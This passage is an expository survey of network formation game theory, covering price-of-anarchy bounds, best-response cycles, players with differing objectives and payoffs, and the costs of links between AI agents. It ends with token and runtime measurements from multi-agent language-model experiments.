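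The 59,280-player network is also an equilibrium only when α is exactly 1. If links cost slightly more, some middle players would gain by replacing their two links with one, and if links cost slightly less, the players who stand for pairs would gain by buying one. Other inefficient equilibria might exist at other prices, but a 1% change in the link price would stop this network from being an equilibrium. For link prices that fall towards zero like a power of 1/n, the ratio is constant. The result settles a theoretical question about the max version and leaves the sum version open, but it gives owners of real agents little reason to expect large losses.

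### Links that need consent

Losses are much larger when both players must agree to a link. *The price of selfish behavior in bilateral network formation* (Corbo and Parkes, 2005) changed the sum version so that a link needs the consent of both players and each pays α. Using pairwise stability in place of Nash equilibrium, it found that the worst case is worse than when one player can open a link alone. Demaine and colleagues then showed that the price of anarchy grows like √α while α is below n, and like n/√α above that, so it is highest, at about √n, when α is close to n.

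In a simple example of an inefficient stable network, 100 arms of seven players each extend from a central hub, making 701 players, and each side pays 100 for a link. The player at the end of an arm would save 4,170 in distance by linking directly to the hub, but the hub would save only 12 and have to pay 100, so it refuses. No other pair would both gain from a link either, and nobody can cut a link without losing contact with part of the network. The network is therefore stable, although it costs 3.6 times as much as a star.

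This is the same conflict over the hub as in the connections model, and a payment would resolve it in the same way. The player at the end of the arm could pay the hub 90 for the link and still be far better off. In the original game, that player would open the link itself.

The effect is even stronger in the max version. Suppose that 301 players form three arms of 100 around a hub, and each side pays 1 for a link. If two players consider adding a link, the one nearer the hub gains nothing from it, because the end of at least one other arm stays as far away as before. This network costs about 38 times as much as a star. The unilateral construction, with 120 million players, guarantees a ratio of only 16/3. In general, Demaine and colleagues find that the bilateral max version has a price of anarchy proportional to n/(α + 1) when α is at most n, and at most 2 above that.

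These are worst cases, and typical ones can look different. Corbo and Parkes also compared the average stable network under both rules. It was more efficient with consent than with unilateral links when link costs were low, and less efficient when they were high. Letting owners refuse links therefore doesn't always make the network less efficient.

### Players who act together

Pairwise stability covers only changes to one link at a time, so it doesn't rule out changes that add one link and cut another. In the 701-player example, the hub could drop its link to the first player in an arm and link to the fourth instead. It would pay for the same number of links and save 9 in distance. The fourth player would pay an extra 100 for the link and save 2,082 in distance, so both would gain, and no other player would need to agree.

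*The Impact of Cooperation in Bilateral Network Creation* (Friedrich et al., 2022) studies how coordinated link changes affect the price of anarchy in the sum version, mainly for stable networks that are trees. If players can also swap links, the price of anarchy for trees grows only like the logarithm of α. If any three players can change their links together, it is at most a constant. If groups of any size can do so, the price of anarchy for all networks, not only trees, is constant when α is at most n^(1−ε) or at least n log n, and grows very slowly in between.

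Group coordination also helps in the original game, where one side can open a link alone. If any group of players can change their links together, the price of anarchy is at most 3/2 for α of 2 or more, according to the results that Gawendowicz and colleagues summarise. However, when α is between 1 and 2, no network withstands every such group change. In the six-agent star at α = 1.5, for example, three outer agents could form a triangle in which each buys one link, paying 1.5 for it and saving 2 in distance costs. Allowing more cooperation can therefore remove good equilibria as well as bad ones.

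All of these results assume that every link has the same price and length. Gawendowicz and colleagues let both vary from pair to pair, so that a link of length w costs each side α × w and adds w to the distance. If the lengths can be anything, letting groups of any size change their links together doesn't improve the worst case, and the price of anarchy can still be as high as α + 1.

Cooperation helps if the lengths obey the *triangle inequality*, which means that a direct link is never longer than a detour through a third player. For α up to n, the worst pairwise stable network then costs about α times the optimum, but the worst network that withstands all group changes costs only about √α times the optimum. At α = 100, these factors are roughly 100 and 10, though constant factors matter too. The improvement comes from letting groups propose new links together; letting one player propose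 several links at once, with each new partner's consent, isn't enough.

Physical cables usually satisfy the triangle inequality, but links between software agents may not. Two agents with incompatible data formats might need months of work to connect directly, but each could connect in a day to a third agent that reads both formats.

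## Whether best-response dynamics settle

Bounds on the price of anarchy don't apply to a network whose owners never stop changing their links. Whether they stop can depend on whether they move in turn or at the same time. Suppose two agents each gain 1 from being connected, and either can buy the link alone for 0.4. If they move in turn, the first buys the link and nets 0.6, the second gets 1 for free, and neither has a reason to change. If they move at the same time, both buy. Each then drops its own link to save 0.4, because the other's is enough. The connection disappears, both buy again, and the cycle repeats forever, although each agent plays a best response every time.

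A little randomness solves the problem. If each agent skips a round with probability 1/2, there is an even chance in every round that exactly one of them acts, and the network settles as soon as that happens. The chance that it is still changing after ten rounds is below 0.1%. Firms whose agents all review their links at midnight would be closer to the simultaneous case than firms that do so whenever a contract ends. (Moving in turn has its own problem. Whoever goes first pays, so each owner would rather wait.)

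### The rules of a single move

A full description of the process must specify who moves, what that agent knows and which changes it may make. In *On Dynamics in Selfish Network Creation*, Kawald and Lenzner (2012) let one agent move at a time. A *move policy* picks the agent from those that can lower their cost, for example at random or by choosing the one with the highest cost. The process stops when no agent can lower its cost.

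Most models assume that every agent sees the whole network. *Network Creation Games with Traceroute-Based Strategies* calls this realistic only for small networks, and gives each player the partial view that common network-probing tools would produce. Owners of AI agents probably have a partial view too, since a firm knows its own contracts but not those between its partners and others. The firm may stop changing its links only because it can't see a better one.

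The permitted changes differ from model to model:

- In the *swap game*, an agent replaces one of its links with another.
- In the *greedy buy game*, it adds, cuts or swaps one link that it pays for.
- In the *buy game*, which is the original network creation game, it changes any number of the links it pays for at once.

### Potential functions

A *potential function* assigns each network a number that rises with every improving move, whoever makes it. The process can therefore never return to an earlier network. Because the number of possible networks is finite, the process must stop, and it can stop only at a network where no agent has an improving move. A game in which every sequence of improving moves ends has the *finite improvement property*. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that a finite game has this property exactly when it has a potential function.

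*On the Structure of Equilibria in Basic Network Formation* (Nikoletseas, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example. Agents can only swap links, and an agent's payoff is the sum of its partners' link counts. Suppose an agent swaps a partner with three links for one with five. The new partner now has six links, so the agent's payoff rises by 6 − 3 = 3. The potential is half the sum of the squares of all agents' link counts. The old and new partners together contributed (9 + 25)/2 = 17 before the swap and (4 + 36)/2 = 20 after it, so the potential also rises by 3.

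The two changes are equal for every swap. With n agents, the potential rises by at least 1 per swap and can't exceed n³/2, so 20 agents stop after at most 4,000 swaps. Agents also settle when they know much less. If a randomly chosen agent can look up only c random non-partners at each step, the expected number of steps until they settle is at most n⁵/(2c).

Swap games on trees also have a potential. When an agent's cost is the sum of its distances, the potential is the negative of the total cost. Each link in a tree is the only connection between two parts of the network. If an agent moves the far end of its link to a more central place in the other part, the total distance to that part falls by the same amount for everyone on the agent's side. The total cost therefore falls whenever the mover's cost does. Kawald and Lenzner show that 100 agents need at most 97 swaps to settle if only a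 link's owner may swap it and the agent with the highest cost always moves next.

*On Strong Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Network Creation Games* (Janus and de Keijzer, 2018) proves that best-response play in the original game always ends when the link price α is below 1. An agent's best response is then to buy a link to everyone who hasn't bought one to it, and to drop any duplicates. Each such move increases the number of links that exactly one side has bought, which can't rise forever.

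### Three agents who need three links and have two

On networks that are not trees, agents can keep swapping links forever. Kawald and Lenzner prove this with a cycle of three moves in a game where an agent's cost is its distance to the farthest other agent.

The same three moves occur in the following network of nine agents. A, B and C are linked to their clients a, b and c, respectively. Three relays, x, y and z, are all linked to each other. x is also linked to a and C, y to b and A, and z to c and B. These 12 links never change. Two more links run between A, B and C, at first A–B and B–C.

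1. A is three steps from c. It replaces its link to B with one to C, which puts everyone within two steps of it.
2. B used to reach a through A, and is now three steps away. It replaces its link to C with one to A.
3. C used to reach b through B, and is now three steps away. It replaces its link to A with one to B, which restores the original network.

A needs a link to C, B needs one to A, and C needs one to B. Meeting all three needs takes three links, but a swap never adds one. The clients are three links from each other, but no single swap would fix that. Only one agent can improve at each step, so no rule about who moves next can stop the cycle.

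A has one other equally good swap, which is to replace its link to y with one to z. That swap would end the process at once, so whether the process settles depends on how A breaks the tie. Kawald and Lenzner give another example, with costs based on the sum of distances, in which the best swap is unique at every step and agents that always play best responses never settle.

### Cycles when agents buy links

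The original network creation game has best-response cycles too. Kawald and Lenzner's example has seven agents and works for any α between 7 and 8. Suppose α is 7.5 and the agents form a chain, 1–2–3–4–5–6–7. Agent 1 pays for its link to 2, and agent 5 for its link to 6.

| Move | Change in link cost | Mover's total distance | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 swaps its link to 2 for one to 5 | None | Falls from 21 to 15 | 6 |
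| 2 buys a link to 6 | +7.5 | Falls from 19 to 11 | 0.5 |
| 5 cuts its link to 6 | −7.5 | Rises from 9 to 16 | 0.5 |

The result is the chain 1–5–4–3–2–6–7, with agents 2 through 5 in reverse order. The same three moves, with agents 2 and 5 swapping roles, restore the original chain.

The order of moves can help the dynamics settle here. Suppose agent 3 pays for 2–3, agent 4 for 3–4 and 4–5, and agent 6 for 6–7. If agent 7 moves first, a best response is to buy a link to 3. Agent 5 then cuts its link to 6, and agents 1 and 6 each swap their link for one to 3. After these four moves, no agent can gain by changing its links. Kawald and Lenzner could not construct a buy-game cycle in which only one agent can improve at each step, so a good move policy might always lead to a stable network when every link is possible.

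Best-response dynamics may never settle when some links are impossible. If the seven agents can use only the links in the original chain plus 1–5 and 2–6, each step of the cycle has exactly one improving move, so the network can never settle. Refusals and incompatible data formats restrict real agents in a similar way.

Requiring consent doesn't guarantee settling either. Kawald and Lenzner give an example with 11 agents in which both sides must agree to a link and each pays between 5 and 6 for it. From one starting network, no sequence of improving moves reaches a stable network. Sharing the cost of links can thus make the process less likely to settle. *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* (2026) finds a six-move best-response cycle in a game whose links work only at set times.

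Narrowing agents' interests doesn't guarantee that they settle. *Network Creation Games with 2-Neighborhood Maximization* (de la Haye, Lenzner and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose cost is α per link plus 1 for every agent more than two steps away. It finds a cycle of six improving moves, which are all swaps and need not be best responses. Because a swap leaves the number of links unchanged, the cycle exists for every α. If agents care only about direct partners and a new link doesn't affect existing ones, each pair can decide separately, and such cycles don't arise.

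### When some route leads to an equilibrium

A game is *weakly acyclic* if, from every network, at least one sequence of improving moves leads to an equilibrium. Other sequences may still cycle forever. If the next improving move is chosen at random, and each one has some chance of being chosen, the process reaches an equilibrium with probability one.

Janus and de Keijzer prove that the network creation game is weakly acyclic at α = 1, meaning that some sequence of improving moves leads from any starting network to an equilibrium. For α from 2 up to n/2, they prove that such a sequence exists from every tree. For example, ten agents in a chain with α = 4 can form a star in 14 moves. First, the seven agents that are two or more steps from a central agent each buy a link to it, which shortens their total distance to the others by at least 5. Then the owners of the seven old links that bypass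 the centre cut them, and each cut saves the link price of 4 and adds 1 to the owner's distance. Their paper leaves open whether the game is weakly acyclic from all starting networks when α is between 2 and n/2.

Bala and Goyal's proof that play settles relies on the same idea. In each round, every player keeps its current links with some fixed probability (the inertia) and otherwise switches to a best response, choosing randomly among ties. There is therefore always some chance that players move in the order needed to settle. With one-way flow, Bala and Goyal show that such an order exists from any network and leads to a cycle or the empty network, where no player wants to change its links. Because the process keeps getting new chances to follow such an order, it reaches one of these networks with probability one.

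### Peers that may never settle

In all the examples so far, an equilibrium exists, though the agents may fail to find it. *On the Topologies Formed by Selfish Peers* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) describes a game that may have no equilibrium. The players are computers in a peer-to-peer network, where users exchange data directly. Each peer has a cost of α for every peer whose address it stores, plus a cost for its *stretch* to every other peer, which is the length of the route through the network divided by the direct distance.

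The price of anarchy in this model is proportional to α or n, whichever is smaller. No stretch in an equilibrium can exceed α + 1, because otherwise a direct link would cost less than the detour. The total cost is therefore at most about 2αn², while the optimum costs at least roughly αn + n². Losses of this order can occur even when all the peers lie on a line. Selfish peers can therefore do far worse here than in the original network creation game, which has a constant price of anarchy over most link prices. One difference is that stretch is relative, so a detour between two close neighbours can cost as much as one between distant peers.

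The smallest version of their unstable example has five peers and α = 0.6. P and Q are close to each other, and X, Y and Z are farther away, with Y between X and Z. P links to X, Q links to Y, and neighbours within each group link to each other.

1. P adds a link to Y. This costs 0.6 and lowers its total stretch by about 0.91.
2. Q can now reach Y through P, so it switches its own link from Y to Z.
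3. P can now reach Z through Q, and Y through X. It drops its link to Y, which saves 0.6 and adds only 0.55 in stretch.
4. Q has lost its short route through P and switches its link back to Y.

Moscibroda and colleagues prove that in every other arrangement, some peer also has a reason to change its links. Even a coordinator who could set all the links could not create a network that every peer would keep.

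They also show that deciding whether a given set of peers has an equilibrium is *NP-hard*. A fast algorithm for this problem would also give fast algorithms for a large class of other problems for which nobody has found one. The proof turns a logical formula into a set of peers. Each clause of the formula becomes a group similar to the unstable one above, and making the clause true creates a short detour that stabilises the group. The network can settle exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. An owner can still check a handful of agents by trying every network, but there is probably no method that is fast on all large networks.

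### Why models allow one change at a time

A single best response can be hard to compute too. An agent with 50 possible partners can choose among 2^50 sets of links, more than a quadrillion. In the two-step game, an agent that wants to be near everyone must choose partners so that everyone else is a partner or a partner's partner. Finding the smallest such set of partners is essentially the *dominating set* problem, which is NP-hard, and de la Haye and colleagues base their hardness proof on it. Computing a best response in the original network creation game is also NP-hard. Nikoletseas and colleagues point out that players with limited computing power therefore can't tell whether they are in an equilibrium. Alon and co-authors introduced the swap game for this reason.

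Single-link changes are easy to check. An agent with five links and 50 possible partners has 275 options: 45 links to add, 5 to cut and 225 swaps. However, a network in which no agent gains from a single change is only a *greedy equilibrium*, and its total cost can be much higher than the optimum.

In one of de la Haye and colleagues' constructions, with 30 agents and α = 1.5, the total cost is nearly six times that of a star. Ten agents pay for nine links each. Any one of them could lower its cost from 13.5 to 11 by replacing all nine with two well-chosen links, but no change to a single link would lower it. With 300 agents, the network costs about 56 times as much as a star. So AI agents that have stopped adjusting their links one by one may not have reached a Nash equilibrium, and their network may still have a high total cost.

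### How often the process fails

The cycles above are carefully constructed, and Kawald and Lenzner looked for others by simulation. They started from random networks and let agents make the best available single-link change. The next agent to move was either chosen at random or the one with the highest cost. In several million runs, they found no cycle. In the greedy buy game with costs based on the sum of distances, no run with n agents took more than 7n moves. Link prices ranged from n/10 to n, and almost all the final networks were stars.

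Kawald and Lenzner observed that an improving move very often raises other agents' costs, as it does in the cycles. Those agents can usually make up the loss when their turn comes. A cycle requires a sequence of moves in which these gains and losses cancel exactly, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

Best-response dynamics settle less reliably in games in general. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) reviews work by Wiese and Heinrich, who generated games with random payoffs. The share of these games in which best-response dynamics reach an equilibrium falls to zero as the number of players or strategies grows. The paper also describes games in which players who accept any improvement usually reach an equilibrium if there is one, while players who accept only the best response usually don't.

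The simulations are good evidence that network creation games normally settle under the conditions that Kawald and Lenzner tested. Only one agent moved at a time, every agent saw the whole network, any two agents could link, and the price of a link never changed. A network of AI agents may meet none of these conditions. The simulated agents also shared the same kind of objective, whereas two agents with opposed aims can keep undoing each other's changes.

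## What changes when agents have different objectives

In most of the games so far, every player wants to be near every other player and has the same link costs. Separate owners can differ in three ways. They may value partners differently, as when an advertising agency needs a dozen publishers and ignores the rest. Their link costs may differ, for example if one firm's data format suits its partners and another's doesn't. Or their aims may conflict, with one owner wanting a connection that another wants to prevent.

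### When players value partners differently

Halevi and Mansour changed the network creation game so that each player counts only its distances to certain players, called its *interests*. *Basic Network Creation Games with Communication Interests* (Cord-Landwehr, Kling and colleagues, 2012) summarises their results. An equilibrium exists whenever the link price α is at most 1 or at least 2. The price of anarchy stays below a constant if either α or the average number of interests per player stays fixed as the network grows. In general, with n players, it is at most proportional to √n, and in some networks it grows at least as fast as log n/log log n. For a million players, these bounds are 1,000 and about 5, ignoring constant factors, so the worst case could be severe or fairly mild.

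Cord-Landwehr and colleagues study a swap game on trees, in which a player's cost is its distance to the farthest player it wants to reach. If every player wants to reach every other, no two players in a stable tree are more than three steps apart. If players have narrower interests, a player among n can end up about √n steps from someone it wants to reach, or on the order of 100 steps when there are 10,000 players. The price of anarchy is also proportional to √n, but the best stable tree costs at most twice the optimum.

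Players who want to reach only some of the others can do much worse than players who want to reach everyone. A player with one interest does well, since it can always swap the link that leads towards that interest for a direct one. But if a player has two interests and its only link leads to a point midway between them, any swap that brings one closer takes the other farther away. The same central position suits all players when everyone wants to reach everyone, but there may be no such position when interests differ.

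Halevi and Mansour's players can buy as many links as they are willing to pay for. In *Bounded Budget Connection (BBC) Games*, by Laoutaris, Poplawski and colleagues (2008), each player instead has a fixed budget for one-way links. Each player also has a *preference weight* for every other player, and tries to minimize the sum of its distances to the others, each multiplied by the corresponding weight.

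If all weights, budgets, link costs and link lengths are equal, a stable network always exists. It is also reasonably fair, because in a large network no player's cost is much more than 2 + 1/k times another's, where k is the number of links each player's budget allows. But if the weights alone are unequal, there may be no stable network, even with only 11 players whose budgets allow one link each.

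*A bounded-degree network formation game*, an earlier version of the work by Laoutaris, Rajaraman and colleagues, explains the example step by step. Two players, P and Q, want only to reach each other. Each has to go through one of its own two relays, on the left or on the right. Every relay passes messages to a gatekeeper on the other side. A gatekeeper links to P or Q only while that player offers it a route to a particular relay, and otherwise links to an outsider. As a result, P can reach Q only if they choose the same side, and Q can reach P only if they choose different sides.

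Suppose P has chosen left and Q right. P can't reach Q, so it switches to right. That cuts Q off, so Q switches to left. P then follows to the left, Q goes back to the right, and they are where they started, "like puppies chasing their tails". (At first, the example restricts who may link to whom. The proof then replaces these restrictions with suitable weights.)

The conflict between P and Q comes entirely from what the gatekeepers want; neither P nor Q wants to avoid the other. A designer could therefore find its own aims compatible with its partner's and still end up in a network that never settles.

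Laoutaris and colleagues also prove that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard, as it was for Moscibroda's peers. But an equilibrium always exists if players can buy fractions of links, for example by using each link only part of the time. An agent that divides a fixed number of requests among several suppliers is closer to this version, though the agents may not find the equilibrium. With whole links, best-response dynamics can cycle even when all the weights are equal.

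### When links cost some players more than others

Bala and Goyal's two-way model predicts either a star whose hub pays for every link or a network with no links. *Network Formation with Heterogeneous Players* (Galeotti, Goyal and Kamphorst, 2003) extends the model to players with different values and costs. It finds that differences in value affect how much of the network is connected, while differences in cost affect both that and the network's shape.

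Suppose first that link costs differ between players, but each player's cost is the same for every partner. If all players value each other equally, the prediction of a star still holds and becomes more precise, because only a player whose link cost is below the value of a partner can be the hub. If values also differ, the network may split into separate stars.

Network formation games predict little when a player's cost for a link depends on its partner. Any network without loops is a strict equilibrium if its links cost almost nothing and every other link costs more than a player could gain from the whole network. The theory therefore rules out only networks with loops, unless someone has measured the costs independently. Costs between AI agents probably do depend on the pair, because data formats and contracts differ between agents.

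Some predictions become possible again when costs have more structure. In Galeotti and Goyal (2002), *Network Formation with Heterogeneous Players*, links within a group are cheaper than links between groups. One group ends up connected by links within the group, while members of the other groups link only to outsiders. With two groups of 50, the efficient network has 98 links within groups and one between them. In the equilibrium, a hub in one group pays for links to everyone, 49 in its own group and 50 in the other.

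If a link costs 0.1 within a group and 0.9 between groups, the hub alone spends 49.9 on links, while all the links in the efficient network cost only 10.7. If reaching another player is worth 1, however, both networks produce benefits of 9,900, so the hub's network has a total payoff only 0.4% below the optimum.

A link that two agents cannot form is like a link with an infinite cost. In *The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games*, Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2009) study the network creation game when some pairs cannot link. For many link prices, the price of anarchy then grows as a power of the number of agents, much faster than when every pair can link. Melnichenko (2022) notes in *Selfish Creation of Realistic Networks* that when link costs vary more generally, it is hard to determine even whether an equilibrium exists. Owners who block each other's agents may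 therefore cause losses well beyond the blocked pairs.

### When agents know some of the same things

Partners can also differ in what they know. *Self-organizing Networks of Information Gathering Cognitive Agents* (Alaa, Ahuja and van der Schaar, 2015) studies agents that hold different but partly overlapping information. An agent benefits from all the distinct information it can reach, so a partner that offers only information the agent already has adds nothing. One agent opens and pays for a link, and information flows both ways.

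An equilibrium always exists in this game. If all links cost the same, each connected part of the network is a star, and when that cost is low, every equilibrium is efficient. However, overlapping information combined with unequal link costs can cause large losses.

Suppose ten agents all know the same fact, and an eleventh, Z, knows that fact and one more. A new fact is worth 1 to any agent. Linking to Z costs 1.2, and linking to anyone else costs 0.1. None of the ten will link to Z, because the agent that did would lose 0.2. Z won't open a link either, since it has nothing to learn. If one agent did open a link to Z, the other nine could each link to that agent for 0.1 and gain 0.9. The group misses a net gain of 7.9 because no agent will accept a loss of 0.2.

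Both conditions are necessary. If Z didn't already know the common fact, it would open a link itself for 0.1, and the others would join. If every link cost 0.1, everyone would connect, and if every link cost 1.2, staying apart would be efficient. A small payment would solve the problem, as it would for the hub in the connections model.

Alaa and colleagues study agents that can choose how much information to gather. They find that if the agents' information is strongly correlated, the share that gather any falls towards zero as the group grows, and the rest rely on the few that do. If it is unrelated, the number of gatherers can grow in proportion to the group. A hub that supplies everyone is therefore a more plausible prediction for agents that all need the same market prices than for agents with unrelated specialist knowledge.

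### When one agent wants what another wants to avoid

Suppose two marketplaces for computing time act as hubs, and agents A and B each have a link to one of them. A's designer profits from copying B's bids, which A can see only if they use the same hub. B's designer wants to keep the bids private. A gets a payoff of 1 if they share a hub and 0 otherwise, and B's payoffs are the reverse. Switching hubs is free.

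| Move | A's hub | B's hub | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B leaves for hub 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A follows | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B returns to hub 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A follows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These four moves repeat forever. Changing the order of moves or randomly skipping rounds ended some of the earlier cycles, but neither can end this one, because in each of the four possible arrangements one of the two agents would do better by moving.

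Payments don't help either while the stakes are equal, since B gains exactly what A loses. If privacy were worth 3 to B, B could pay A between 1 and 3 to stay at the other hub, and both would be better off than when A catches up. This might also encourage other firms to follow B to get paid. A hub could end the chase by refusing A, which would decide the dispute in B's favour. A large enough switching cost would also end it, in favour of whoever was ahead at the time.

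The chase doesn't reduce the total payoff, which is 1 in every row, so nothing is lost apart from any cost of switching.

### Conformists and rebels

Two papers from 2026 analyse larger versions of this conflict. Their players choose between options, which could be hubs, and care about what certain neighbours choose. *Conformists* want to match most of their neighbours, *rebels* want to differ from them, and *stubborn agents* never change. In the conflict above, A is a conformist and B is a rebel. The network in these models is fixed and shows only who pays attention to whom, so the results apply to how agents choose a hub, not to how all links form.

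*Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) proves that any game of this kind with two options has an equivalent version with only conformists, rebels and stubborn agents, however much the players' payoffs differ. For example, suppose an agent with ten neighbours joins hub 1 only if more than seven of them use it. It behaves like a conformist with four additional neighbours who always use hub 2, because a majority of 14 is also more than seven.

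In Pei, Cao and Zhang (2026), *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games*, a single pair of neighbours, one conformist and one rebel, can rule out an equilibrium for the whole network. This happens when their other neighbours, if any, are stubborn agents spread evenly over the options. The stubborn agents' influences cancel out, so the conformist keeps switching to match the rebel and the rebel keeps switching away, as in the two-hub example.

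In a broad class of large random networks, such pairs almost certainly occur. Suppose a quarter of players are conformists and a quarter are rebels. Two players who have only each other as neighbours then have a 1/8 chance of being one conformist and one rebel. If the network contains 40 of these isolated pairs, the chance that none combines a conformist with a rebel is below 1%. Pei and colleagues prove that the probability of an equilibrium tends to zero as these networks grow. In their simulations with 100 to 1,500 players, best-response dynamics also found equilibria less often in larger networks.

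This result is weaker than it sounds, because a network of a million agents can lack an equilibrium even if only one such pair keeps switching and everyone else stays put. The pair's other neighbours are all stubborn, so they don't react to the switching. For an owner, the share of agents that keep changing matters more than whether an equilibrium exists.

How often conformists and rebels are neighbours gives some indication of whether play will settle. In an approximation by Cao and colleagues, play tends to settle if there are few such connections, while many can produce regular oscillations. An equilibrium always exists if there are none, or if at least half of every conformist's neighbours are either conformists or stubborn agents at one particular hub. In the second case, all conformists can choose that hub and stay there. The rebels will then settle too, because the game that remains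 has a potential function.

Adding agents can also create an equilibrium. Suppose a third agent, C, joins the two-hub example. C wants to avoid both others, and B also wants to avoid C. If A and B share hub 1 and C uses hub 2, nobody gains by moving. A would have one neighbour at either hub, B would only swap A for C, and C is already alone. This equilibrium is fragile, though, because A and B are both indifferent between the hubs.

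Researchers may be able to predict how often agents use each hub even without an equilibrium. Cao and colleagues consider players who see each neighbour's choice only with some probability, which is realistic for firms that know little about each other's contracts. Play then either settles in a unique equilibrium or approaches a unique long-run distribution over the possible arrangements. Researchers could test such a prediction by recording how often each link exists, even if the links keep changing.

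Under moderate assumptions, a network can have an equilibrium even when an outside opponent attacks it. In *The Price of Anarchy for Network Formation in an Adversary Model* (Kliemann, 2012), an attacker deletes one link after the players have built the network. The players know how the attacker chooses, and each wants to limit the number of others it expects to lose contact with. If a player can build a link without the other's consent, the price of anarchy in large networks is at most about 10 when the attacker picks a link at random, and about 8 when it picks one that separates the most pairs. If links need consent, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to n with the second kind of attacker. The attacker in this model acts only once, whereas A can keep responding to B.

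### Whether payoffs can be added up

The price of anarchy adds up all players' payoffs or costs. Suppose there are two possible networks, X and Y, and two designers.

| Network | First designer | Second designer | Total | Total after multiplying the second designer's payoffs by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21 |

X has the higher total payoff in the original units. Measuring the second designer's payoffs in units a tenth the size makes those numbers ten times larger, which gives Y the higher total. Neither designer would act differently, because each compares only its own payoffs. But if Y is the only equilibrium, the change of units alone lowers the price of anarchy (here, the optimum's total payoff divided by the equilibrium's) from 4/3 to 1.

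The same problem affects the bounded-budget game. Multiplying all of one player's preference weights by ten leaves its best responses unchanged but gives it ten times the influence on the total. In the original network creation game, every player weighs distance against the same link price at the same rate, so adding up their costs is at least consistent.

One reply is to measure all payoffs in dollars, which is possible if the designers are firms that care about profit. A higher total then means that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. This is reasonable for a publisher and an advertising agency. It is less convincing if one agent schedules hospital patients and another trades shares, because what an owner would pay for a link depends on how much money it has as well as how much it values the link. The losers also have no reason to welcome a higher total unless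 the winners actually compensate them.

*Pareto efficiency* doesn't require adding anything up, so it doesn't depend on the units. A network is Pareto efficient if no other network would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This test can still identify failures. With the six agents in the connections model, for example, the empty network was stable although all six preferred the chain. But Pareto efficiency often can't rank one network above another. X and Y are both efficient, and so is every arrangement in the two-hub example.

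A third option is to report each designer's own loss. If Y is the equilibrium, the first designer gets a third of its best possible payoff, and the second gets all of it. Changing the units doesn't affect these fractions, but adding a fixed amount to the payoffs does. If both designers also received 10 in every network, the first designer's fraction would rise from 1/3 to 11/13. The measure therefore works best for quantities with a natural zero, such as delay or lost information.

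Some theoretical results already give guarantees for individual agents. Alaa and colleagues supplement the price of anarchy with a measure of "Maximum Information Loss" for each agent, and Cord-Landwehr and colleagues limit how far any player can be from those it wants to communicate with. An owner deciding whether to join a network would probably find such a guarantee more useful than a bound on the total, because the total could be close to optimal even if that owner did very badly.

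### Who counts as the player

Kliemann uses "player" and "vertex" as synonyms, and in Alaa and colleagues' work an agent can represent either a mobile user or the user's device. This is harmless if each owner has exactly one agent and that agent does what the owner wants, but either assumption can fail for AI agents.

Consider again the star of six agents in the connections model, with δ = 0.8, a link cost of 1 to each side and links that need consent. When six different firms owned the agents, the star fell apart because the hub lost 0.2 on every link. Now suppose that one firm owns both the hub and one of the outer agents. A link from the hub to another firm's agent costs the firm 1. It brings the hub 0.8 and the firm's outer agent 0.64, so the firm gains 0.44 and keeps the link. No other firm wants to change anything, and the star is stable without any fees. (The empty network is still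 stable too.)

A map of the agents and their links doesn't show who owns each agent, which a researcher also needs to know to predict whether the star will last. Results on groups that act together don't fully cover common ownership. In a *strong equilibrium*, which Janus and de Keijzer study, no group of players can change its links so that every member gains. But a firm that owns several agents will also make changes that hurt one of them if the others gain more.

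An agent may also fail to pursue its designer's aim. Suppose B's designer wants to avoid A, but the language model running B keeps whichever link it opened first. A joins B's hub, and the links stop changing. The network looks like an equilibrium, but B's designer would gain if B switched hubs.

Such a failure can help everyone else. If the hub in the six-firm star runs on a model that accepts every request, the star persists. However, the hub's designer loses 1 and will presumably change the agent's instructions after noticing the loss. Experiments in which language models choose partners can show how often they depart from their instructions in this way.

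We have to predict links from what the agents actually do, including any mistakes the designers haven't corrected, but estimate the losses using the designers' payoffs. When the agents' behavior doesn't match those payoffs, a network can be stable for the agents even though its owners would want to change it.

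## What links between AI agents cost and return

To estimate the designers' payoffs, we need to know what links between AI agents cost and return. The simplest games assume that every link has the same fixed cost, that benefits fall with distance, that intermediaries pass messages on intact, and that an extra link does no harm beyond its cost. Researchers have tested versions of all four assumptions on groups of language-model agents. But a single experimenter ran each group, so the results measure the effects of links, not how much separate owners would pay for them.

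### The price of a link

*GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a link from one agent to another as a rule that adds the first agent's reply to the second agent's prompt. The sender writes the reply once, however many agents receive it, but each receiver has to process it. This uses tokens (the word fragments in which model use is measured) and takes up part of the limited amount of text the model can handle at once. In the network creation game, the agent that opens a link pays for it, whereas here much of the cost falls on the receiver, regardless of which agent opened the link.

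*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) measured costs in groups of 4 to 100 agents. It used AgentsNet, a set of coordination tasks in which agents can message only their neighbours in a given network. The results below are for 100 agents on a task in which all of them must reach a consensus.

| Network | Rounds of messages | Tokens (millions) | Runtime (seconds) | Consensus? |
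|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | 2.6 | 922 | Yes |
| Scale-free (a few hubs and many agents with few links) | 11 | 5.7 | 733 | No |
| Hierarchy | 15 | 8.3 | 959 | No |
| Small-world (mostly local links, with some shortcuts) | 15 | 10.7 | 1,010 | No |
| Delaunay (links between nearby points on a plane) | 19 | 18.3 | 1,400 | No |

The complete network has the most links, 4,950, but used the fewest tokens. This is partly because the experiment gave each network up to 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the largest number of steps between any two agents, so that information had time to cross it. A round used more tokens in the complete network than in the scale-free one, about 870,000 against 520,000, but the complete network ran for three rounds and the scale-free one for 11. A chain of 16 agents took 31 rounds and 5.2 million tokens. These results fit a network creation game that penalizes links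 less than delay, so that the complete network is the social optimum.

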